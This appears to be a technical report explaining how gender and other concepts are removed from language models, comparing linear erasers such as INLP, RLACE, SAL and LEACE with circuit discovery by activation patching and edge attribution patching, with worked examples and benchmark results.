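# Can localized circuits make concept removal in language models more precise?

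## What it means to remove a concept from a language model

Concept removal, or concept erasure, means altering a trained language model so that some property of a text, such as the gender of the person it describes, no longer shows in the model's internal vectors or no longer affects its output. A concept here is any property of the input or expected output that someone can label. Some researchers remove concepts for fairness, since a program that sorts job applicants should not sort them by gender. Others remove a concept and check what the model then gets wrong, to find out what it relies on.

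There are two broad ways to remove a concept from a language model. Linear erasure applies a simple geometric operation to the model's internal vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the concept. Circuit editing first looks for the few components that carry the concept, then changes only those. Circuit editing is attractive because it could be precise. If we know where a model represents gender, we should be able to remove gender and leave the rest alone. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "remove" means, and people use the word for several different things.

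### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Most of them assign a probability to every word that could come next in a text, though some older ones, such as BERT, fill in a blank in the middle of a sentence. A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the standard BERT and several thousand in larger models. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position. The running total is called the residual stream.

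Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the residual stream out as a sum. After three layers it is

h₃ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂ + A₃ + M₃

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and each layer contributes two updates, A and M. The A terms come from attention heads, which move information between positions. In "The nurse said that", a head can carry information from the position of "nurse" to the last position, where the model must predict the next word. The M terms come from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on one position at a time. An MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often do the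 work of retrieving facts.

Because the stream is a sum, one can delete a single term and observe the effect. But deleting an early term such as M₁ also changes all the later ones, because M₁ feeds into A₂ and everything after it.

A language model's weights are the matrix entries set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights for a particular text. An edit to activations therefore has to be repeated every time the model runs, while an edit to weights lasts until someone changes the weights again, usually by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller body of text).

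### Directions, probes, circuits and ablation

A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. If texts about women tend to land further along some line than texts about men, that line is a candidate for a gender direction. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because one neuron may respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions. They also warn that even when one direction controls a behaviour, the model may also represent that behaviour in other ways.

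A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a model's internal vectors without changing the model. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If it predicts the concept more accurately than guessing would, the concept is readable at that point in the model.

A circuit is a small set of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of one behaviour. Researchers usually check a circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that it reproduces when everything else is switched off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) scales faithfulness so that 0 is the score of a model with everything switched off and 1 is the score of the intact model.

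Ablating a component, or "switching it off", means replacing its output with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many texts. The choice of value matters because later layers may never receive a zero in ordinary use, so some of the resulting damage may come from the unusual input itself.

### Unreadable, unused, or gone from the weights

Removing a concept such as gender from a model can mean making it unreadable, so that a probe trained on the edited vectors predicts gender no better than guessing. For linear probes, an exact version of this standard is linear guardedness, which holds when no linear predictor of the concept achieves lower loss (the penalty for wrong or overconfident predictions) than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that meets this standard.

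They might instead mean that the model no longer uses gender. The evidence for this would be that changing "he" to "she" in a biography doesn't change the profession the model predicts. Even then, a probe might be able to read gender from every layer.

Or they might mean that the knowledge is gone from the weights, so that the only way to restore it is to teach it to the model again. This is by far the most demanding of the three meanings. An eraser that works on activations doesn't meet it, because it leaves the weights unchanged, and anyone who can switch the eraser off gets the original model back. Removing all knowledge of gender would also be an odd goal, since a model without it could not write correct English about somebody's sister.

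Belrose and colleagues accept that a model cannot use a concept that probes cannot detect, provided the family of probes is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are a weak family, and the layers of a transformer are not linear, so a later MLP may be able to use a trace of gender that no linear probe can detect. Linear guardedness is therefore a firm guarantee that linear probes cannot detect a concept, but a weaker guarantee that the model cannot use it.

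### How a concept can be readable yet unused

The reverse inference, from "readable" to "used", fails more often. A biography that contains the word "she" reveals its subject's gender, and almost any network that preserves traces of its input will preserve that one. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, measured how easily a probe can extract gender from RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Their score is a compression rate, which is roughly how much shorter the list of genders can be made using the model's vectors. RoBERTa scored 4.12 after training to predict professions. An untrained RoBERTa with random weights, which doesn't use gender for anything, scored 5.61.

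A trained model can encode a property that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense was useless for the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the same design trained on ordinary data with mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When they started other models from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%, where chance is 50%.

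The direct way to test whether a model uses a concept is to remove the concept and see how the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Before deletion, a probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer is right 59% of the time. Deleting that information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Fine-grained part of speech had a similar probe score (89.5%), but deleting it reduced word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%.

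A finding that a model does not use a concept applies only to the place in the network where it was tested. For the phrase result, Elazar and colleagues removed the information just before the final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) describes a similar complication in two-layer transformers that learned to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could estimate nesting depth from the residual stream (a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth), yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points. But further interventions showed that the depth directions do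 help to steer attention.

An edit guided by a probe risks targeting features that matter to the probe but have little effect on the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks down the direction of a truthfulness probe with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a long learned list. Ablating 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped that answer between true and false on 13% of statements. Ablating 16 features that mattered only to the probe flipped it on 6%, and ablating 16 random features flipped it on 1%.

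### Factual and stereotypical gender

Gender is the running example in what follows. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark of gendered predictions, separates factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, from stereotypical gender, which people assume from a stereotype. In "The sister is nice, isn't she", the gender is factual, so a model that completes the sentence with "he" has made a mistake about English. In "The nurse is nice, isn't she", the gender is stereotypical, and a model that always completes the sentence with "she" is assuming that nurses are women.

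Most people who want to remove gender from a model want to remove only the stereotypes. A translation system should not turn every engineer into a man, but it should keep grandmothers female. This is difficult because stereotypical and factual gender affect the same outputs. The part of the model that raises the probability of "she" after "sister" may well also raise it after "nurse". A linear eraser removes whatever its training labels mark, so if the label is simply "female", it targets factual gender as well as stereotypes.

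### Bias in Bios

Much of the evidence on removing gender comes from one task, predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The classifier is given each biography without its opening sentence, which names the occupation. In their invented example, Nancy Lee graduated with honours from Lehigh University and has experience in patient support. The classifier should predict "nurse" for her and for a man with the same record. The gender labels are binary because they come from the pronouns in each biography.

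De-Arteaga and colleagues measure bias with the true positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier correctly places there. The gender gap is the women's rate minus the men's. Such a gap can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 80% of the men. It finds 12 women and 64 men, so a recruiter working from its list would see about 16% women, compared with 20% among all the surgeons.

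Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before classification only partly removes the link between an occupation's gender gap and its share of women. When De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this "scrubbing" on three kinds of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74. It stayed high because the classifiers also used other words that correlate with gender.

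Marks and colleagues later built a harder version of the task that several circuit-editing experiments use. Its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so profession and gender both predict the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the vectors of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to detect gender. These figures measure what the classifier uses to decide, not how readable gender is in Pythia's vectors.

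### Precision and the three tests

Removing a concept from a model involves a trade-off between how much of the concept is removed and how much else is damaged. Setting every activation to zero would remove gender completely, while leaving the model alone would do no damage. This report therefore defines precision by the damage done at a given level of removal. One edit is more precise than another if it removes as much of the concept and does less damage to everything else. An edit that does less damage but also removes less is not necessarily more precise, because it may just change the model less.

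Some damage comes from the size of an edit, regardless of the concept being removed. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 585 directions to make part of speech unreadable in BERT. Deleting 585 random directions lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 56.5%. Belrose and colleagues try to limit this kind of harm by finding the smallest change to the vectors that still achieves linear guardedness, and they call the result "surgical". That aim is sensible, but a small change in distance is not the same as a small loss of ability, so researchers have to measure the loss separately.

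Three tests recur in the rest of the comparison:

- Completeness: how little of the concept one can still read from the edited model or see in its behaviour.
- Collateral damage: how much knowledge or ability the model has lost that the edit was meant to leave alone.
- Return: how much of the concept comes back when someone fine-tunes the edited model. Such a trial is a relearning test.

An edit can do well on one of these and badly on another, and even different measures of completeness can give conflicting results. The clearest case comes from Orgad and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa on Bias in Bios after altering the training data in various ways. This method raises the same questions as linear erasure and circuit editing, though it is neither. They then froze the language model and retrained only the final classification layer on the original biased data. In the table, "readability"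 is their compression score for gender, and "bias" is the correlation between the gender gap and the share of women in each profession.

| Training data | Readability | Bias | Bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Gendered words scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

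Discarding biographies until each profession had as many women as men cut the bias in the output by more than half. But gender remained about as readable from the model's vectors as before (the difference from 4.12 is not statistically significant), and most of the bias came back once the last layer was retrained on the old data. Scrubbing, by contrast, made gender much harder to read but hardly changed the bias in the output. In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues did not train RoBERTa and fitted only a classifier on the balanced data. Bias was 0.15, lower than any value in the table, although RoBERTa's vectors could not have changed.

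None of those figures measure collateral damage, which can go unnoticed when the bias score is good. Veloso and Schütze ablated the 50 neurons most responsible for stereotyped gender predictions in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, which a bias benchmark would count as an improvement. But the probability of the correct answer when gender was a matter of fact also fell, from 91% to 80%.

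## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

A linear eraser takes no account of a model's attention heads or neurons. It treats the vectors at some point in the network as a cloud of points and applies the same affine function to each of them:

r(x) = Px + b

where x is the original vector, P is a matrix and b is a constant vector. If P flattens the cloud in the right way, texts about women and texts about men end up so mixed that no linear classifier can sort them. If P flattens too little, a classifier still works, and if it flattens too much, the vectors lose other information that the model needs. The methods that researchers published between 2020 and 2023 differ mainly in how they choose P.

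A toy case with two numbers per vector makes the differences easy to check by hand. Suppose half the texts are about women (label z = +1) and half about men (z = −1). Women's texts average (1, 0) and men's average (−1, 0), so the overall mean is zero. The covariance matrix of the vectors, and their covariance with the label, are

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and σ = (1, 0)

So x₁ and x₂ each have variance 2 and tend to rise and fall together, but only x₁ covaries with gender. A classifier can still use x₂, because subtracting some of it from x₁ cancels part of the variation in x₁ that is unrelated to gender. The best least-squares predictor is (2x₁ − x₂)/3, which has a correlation of 0.82 with the label, compared with 0.71 for x₁ alone.

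### Iterative nullspace projection (INLP)

Early projection methods deleted directions that people had chosen by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, learned the directions from labelled data instead. Their method, INLP, is the loop that Elazar and colleagues then used in *Amnesic Probing*:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w.
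2. Delete the component of every x that lies along w, which makes this classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that w scores as zero. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older collection of fixed word vectors, using the 7,500 words closest to each end of the he–she line. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP, which learns the directions to delete, lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions lowered it only to 80.7%.

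INLP deletes too much. Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for the Bias in Bios biographies, and accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

The toy case shows why INLP needs so many rounds. With a least-squares classifier, the first round deletes the direction (2, −1), since those are the weights of the best predictor. The remaining component, along (1, 2), still contains some of x₁ and has a correlation of 0.27 with gender. A second round deletes that too, leaving nothing of the vector. Deleting x₁ would have been enough, but INLP deletes more because the best direction for detecting gender is generally not the direction in which the two groups differ.

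A trained classifier can also pick up features that merely accompany the concept, and INLP then deletes those features too. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that classifiers picked up such features even in a set-up designed to favour learning the concept's own features.

### Adversarial projection (RLACE)

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a linear classifier to minimize its loss, and the other chooses k directions to delete to maximize that loss. INLP deletes the direction of the best current classifier, whereas the second player here looks for the deletion that gives the best remaining classifier the highest possible loss.

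For least-squares regression, the exact solution to the game is to delete the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the label. In the toy case, that direction is (1, 0). INLP's first step generally deletes a different direction, which let Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

They found no such formula for ordinary classification. The search is also awkward because the average of two projections is usually not a projection, which leaves gaps in the set of allowed answers. Their method, RLACE (the R stands for "relaxed"), fills the gaps by allowing the averages too, then improves the classifier and the eraser in alternating small steps.

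They compared the two methods on Bias in Bios with a frozen BERT, after compressing its vectors to 300 dimensions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Eraser | Directions deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

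Removing one well-chosen direction erased gender as effectively as removing a hundred poorly chosen ones, and it lowered profession accuracy by 0.3 percentage points instead of 7.2. At least for linear classifiers, gender was not spread widely through BERT's vectors, although INLP's long list of directions had made it look that way.

RLACE searches for its solution step by step and can stop slightly short of it. In a later comparison by Belrose and colleagues, it reduced accuracy on BERT nearly to chance, but took about a hundred times as long as their method.

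### Spectral removal (SAL)

Another method, SAL, finds the direction without training a classifier. Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, compute the covariance between each entry of the vectors and each label. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the labels, and delete the top k. In the toy case, SAL deletes x₁, turning (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). Fitting it to BERT's biography vectors took 0.35 seconds, compared with 35 minutes for INLP.

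SAL removes too little if k is too small. On GloVe, deleting one direction had no effect on how well a linear classifier predicted gender, while deleting two reduced its accuracy to 50.2%. A label with two values should need only one direction. The second was probably needed because the formula in the paper does not subtract the averages first. If the vectors are not already centred on zero, the top direction may mostly reflect the average word vector, leaving gender for the second.

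With two directions deleted, SAL reduced task accuracy much less than INLP did. Profession accuracy on Bias in Bios fell from 80% to 78% with SAL and to 69% with INLP. The difference was largest in an experiment on predicting the sentiment of tweets, where the concept to remove was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other, INLP reduced sentiment accuracy from 72% to 52%, and SAL left it at 72%. INLP also reduced the gap in true positive rates between the groups from 0.40 to 0.01, compared with 0.18 for SAL, but a classifier that is close to guessing will have similar rates for both groups.

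For a concept with two values, an even simpler method is to delete the direction that joins the two group averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that this single deletion, called Mean Projection, hid gender in word vectors about as well as INLP's 35 rounds and changed words' nearest neighbours less.

### Why equal averages are enough

Mean Projection works because of a theorem that Belrose and colleagues proved the following year. They showed that these three statements are equivalent:

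- Linear guardedness holds for every convex loss.
- Every group has the same average vector.
- Every entry of the vector has zero covariance with every label.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss used to train most classifiers are both convex. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) gave an earlier definition of guardedness, which required only that the information a family of predictors can extract be below some threshold.

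Equal averages guarantee guardedness because the loss is convex and the predictor is linear. By convexity, a predictor's average loss on women's texts is at least the loss it would have if it gave each of those texts their average score. That average score is also the score of their average vector, since the predictor is linear. The same holds for men's texts. If the two average vectors are identical, the predictor can therefore do no better than giving every text the same score, which is a constant guess.

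The converse takes a little calculus. Label women 1 and men 0, let p be the share of women, and use logistic loss. The best constant guess is then a probability of p for every text. Now let the predictor also use the vector x, with weights w that start at zero. The slope of the loss with respect to w at that point is

E[(p − z)x] = −Cov(x, z)

where E means the average over all texts. Unless the covariance is zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant guess was not the best available. And because Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the women's and men's averages, zero covariance is the same thing as equal averages.

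The covariance of Px + b with the label is Pσ, so the eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pσ = 0. SAL meets this condition if it deletes enough directions, and so does Mean Projection. The condition determines what P must delete but not where P sends everything else, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses that freedom.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖², of any affine function that satisfies Pσ = 0. Each entry of the edited vector is a weighted sum of the original entries plus a constant, and Pσ = 0 means that this sum is uncorrelated with the label. LEACE therefore replaces each entry with the closest such sum. This is an ordinary least-squares problem that can be solved separately for each entry, so the solution remains the best one even if the distance weights some entries more than others.

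In the toy case the only sums uncorrelated with gender are multiples of x₂. The multiple closest to x₁ is x₂/2, since the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1 and the variance of x₂ is 2. The multiple closest to x₂ is x₂ itself. So LEACE maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂), and the mean squared change is

E[(x₁ − x₂/2)²] = 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

SAL and Mean Projection use an orthogonal projection, which moves each point perpendicularly onto the remaining space. The result is (0, x₂), with a mean squared change of E[x₁²] = 2. Both this projection and LEACE prevent a linear classifier from reading gender, but LEACE keeps the part of x₁ that x₂ can predict.

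The general formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, and W = Σ^(−1/2) is a whitening matrix, which stretches and squeezes the cloud until it has variance 1 in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened covariance Wσ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. After whitening, perpendicular directions are uncorrelated, so an orthogonal projection gives the least-squares answer.

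In the toy case, whitening moves the point (2, 2) to about (1.15, 1.15) and turns σ into about (0.79, −0.21). The whitened point's component along that direction is also about (0.79, −0.21). Undoing the whitening turns this component into (1, 0), and subtracting it from (2, 2) gives (1, 2), whose first coordinate matches the shortcut x₂/2.

For a concept with two values, and a Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

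r(x) = x − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

The numerator of the fraction is, up to a constant, the score of the best least-squares classifier. LEACE uses the classifier's direction to measure how much gender a vector contains, then subtracts that amount along the line between the two group averages. INLP uses the classifier's direction for both steps, and SAL uses the line between the averages for both. The two directions are the same if the vectors are centred and whitened. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, in that case, the common practice of deleting a "steering direction" from a model's activations is the same as LEACE.

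The smaller edit matters most when the rest of the model stays frozen. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that two erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if one refits a linear classifier afterwards without penalizing large weights. In the toy case, a new classifier can get only x₂ from either (x₂/2, x₂) or (0, x₂). But nobody retrains a whole language model after each edit, and its existing layers will respond differently to the two vectors.

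LEACE also deletes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment from *Amnesic Probing* with 18 broad parts of speech, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasing with INLP affected word prediction most at layer 6, while erasing with LEACE affected it most at layer 11. Conclusions about where a model uses a concept can therefore depend on how cleanly the eraser removes it.

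### Concept scrubbing

Erasing a concept at one layer does not guarantee that it stays erased at the next. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. They fit an eraser to the input of the first layer, apply it, run the edited vectors through that layer, fit a second eraser to the result, and continue through the last layer. Each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model would be fitted to the wrong vectors.

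They scrubbed part of speech from seven models in two families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. For each family, they used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the result, with part-of-speech labels from an automatic tagger. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at each layer. The table gives each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, in bits per byte. The last column is for a predictor that uses only how common each token is, without any context.

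| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

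Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that SAL does extra damage to other features. The second conclusion is well supported, because both methods make part of speech linearly unreadable. The loss of that information therefore cannot explain why LLaMA 7B does much worse after SAL (3.24) than after LEACE (1.73).

The LEACE column needs caution for the same reason. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predict text worse than a table of token frequencies. It is hard to believe that losing part-of-speech information alone would do that, and some of the harm probably comes from the combined effect of dozens of edits. The random control doesn't separate these causes, because it matches the number of deleted directions but not the size of the change to the vectors. Random directions may contain less of what the model uses.

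Scrubbing also exposed a practical problem with LEACE. Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make a vector longer (in the toy case it turns (0, 2) into (1, 2)). In early experiments, vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation broke down. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still achieves linear guardedness because any mixture of two matrices that satisfy Pσ = 0 also satisfies it.

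The damage was much smaller for gender in speech recognition. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, scrubbed the speaker's gender from Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, two transformers that turn speech into text. On the Librispeech audiobook recordings, Wav2Vec2's word error rate rose from 2.76% to 2.77%. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, a small absolute increase but 40% more errors. Speech recognition depends less on the speaker's gender than language modelling does on part of speech, so these results are only weak evidence of how much scrubbing a more useful concept would harm a model.

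Krishnan and colleagues also trained linear probes before and after each layer. Gender was barely readable in the edited input to every layer, but the early layers made it almost fully readable again in their output. Only the last two layers did not restore it. Even when scrubbing removes a concept from the input to every layer, the layers can therefore still reconstruct it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

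Linear guardedness holds exactly for the vectors used to fit the eraser, but on new texts from the same source, the group averages will differ slightly by chance. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the squared difference, measured after whitening, grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of the vectors and n is the number of examples. A model with vectors twice as long therefore needs about twice as many labelled texts for the same protection. The theorem does not cover texts from a different source.

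The restriction to convex losses also matters because accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose three women's texts have the values −1, −1 and 2 along some direction, and three men's texts have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so the concept is linearly guarded and logistic regression would make the same prediction for every text. But classifying negative values as women's texts and positive values as men's is right for four of the six. Nonlinear classifiers can do even better, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example where a curved boundary separates the two groups after LEACE.

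Equal averages overall also do not guarantee equal averages within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues saw this problem when they designed INLP, so in their Bias in Bios experiments they trained each classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. LEACE includes no such step. When Belrose and colleagues used it on the BERT biographies, the overall gender gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, although gender was still linearly guarded.

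He and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when the concept is associated with the task. Suppose 80% of the women in a dataset are nurses and 20% are professors, with the proportions reversed for men. A classifier that gives nurses an average score of 1 and professors 0, whatever their gender, gives women an average of 0.8 and men 0.2. Under linear guardedness, those two averages must be equal. For nurses to still score 1 point higher than professors among both women and men, women must score 0.6 points lower than men in the same profession. Otherwise, the classifier must separate the professions less well for one gender than for the other, or not separate them at all. He and colleagues did not test language models, but they found such leftover differences after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces.

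Their remedy is a variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each profession. The vectors can still contain whatever information about gender the profession itself provides, so the variant gives up linear guardedness over the dataset as a whole. It is the better choice for treating male and female nurses equally, but making gender linearly unreadable requires the original.

LEACE also does not guarantee that any particular ability will be preserved. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes this point about tasks whose directions overlap with the concept's. LEACE minimises how far the vectors move, but its formula does not account for what the model uses them for. Holstege and colleagues add that information in SPLICE, which also deletes σ but leaves the covariance between the vectors and a chosen task label unchanged. This requires naming the task in advance, and it is possible only if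 the task's direction differs from the concept's. SPLICE does not resolve the conflict over nurses and professors either. He and colleagues show that because it preserves the task signal, it must leave gender linearly readable within at least one profession.

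## Finding the circuit that carries gender

Fitting a linear eraser takes labelled vectors and some algebra, but it doesn't show which attention heads or neurons put gender into the vectors. Editing a circuit requires finding those components first. The usual method is to change the gender in a prompt and trace which parts of the model carry the change through to the output.

### Paired prompts and activation patching

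Researchers begin by treating the model as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats every attention head and every MLP as a node. Each node has an edge to every later node, because later nodes read its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers study more than any other, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. It has as many as 32,491 edges because each head has three separate inputs. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the output.

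The next step is to write pairs of prompts that differ in gender. In one pair from Hanna and colleagues' gender task, GPT-2 tends to continue the "clean" prompt, "The nurse said that", with "she" and the "corrupted" prompt, "The man said that", with "he". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. Hanna and colleagues measure the model's preference by subtracting the logit of "he" from the logit of "she". A logit is the score that a model converts into a probability, and a difference of 2 makes "she" about 7.4 times as likely as "he".

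Suppose the difference is 2 for the nurse and −3 for the man. Activation patching can then test a single edge, such as the one from a particular head to the output:

1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the output of every node.
2. Run it on "The nurse said that", but make the chosen edge carry the head's saved output from the first run.
3. Compare the new logit difference with the original 2.

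If the difference falls from 2 to 0.5, the edge carries a large part of what distinguishes the two prompts. If it stays at 2, the edge has no effect on its own. The circuit includes every edge whose effect exceeds a chosen threshold.

The result depends on the corrupted prompt. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a stereotype but also adds a word that is male by definition, so an edge that responds only to factual gender can score highly in a search for stereotypes. *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) instead replaced professions with "broadcaster", because its models' predictions for that word were the most gender-neutral. This is a better way to look for stereotypes, but it doesn't show whether the same edges also process factual gender, as in "sister".

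### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

Testing edges one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and the Llama 2 model that Chandna and colleagues studied has about 1.6 million edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates all the effects together. It needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to work out how a small change in each activation would change the loss. Here the loss L is the logit difference with its sign reversed, so it rises as the preference for "she" weakens. The estimate for an edge from node u to node v is

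score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. EAP thus multiplies the distance that patching would move the edge's value by the steepness of the loss at the starting point.

The slope can be misleading. Suppose an edge carries the number 2 for the nurse and 0 for the man. The preference for "she" rises by 3 as the number goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. Patching this edge would raise the loss by 3, but EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 2) × 0 = 0 because the slope at 2 is zero.

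Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over several points between the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts' tokens, and m is the number of steps. When k = m, the input is the clean prompt. At smaller k, it is a blend in which the vector for "nurse" has moved part of the way towards the vector for "man", and no real word has the resulting vector.

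If the edge's number in the example changes in proportion to the input, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes of the loss at those points are −3, −3, 0, 0 and 0, which average −1.2, so the score is (0 − 2) × (−1.2) = 2.4. The true effect is 3, and more steps would bring the score closer to it. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice.

With EAP-IG, researchers can also score an edge by how much it changes the model's probabilities for all possible next words, instead of just "she" and "he". Plain EAP can't do this, because the slope of that measure is always zero at the starting point.

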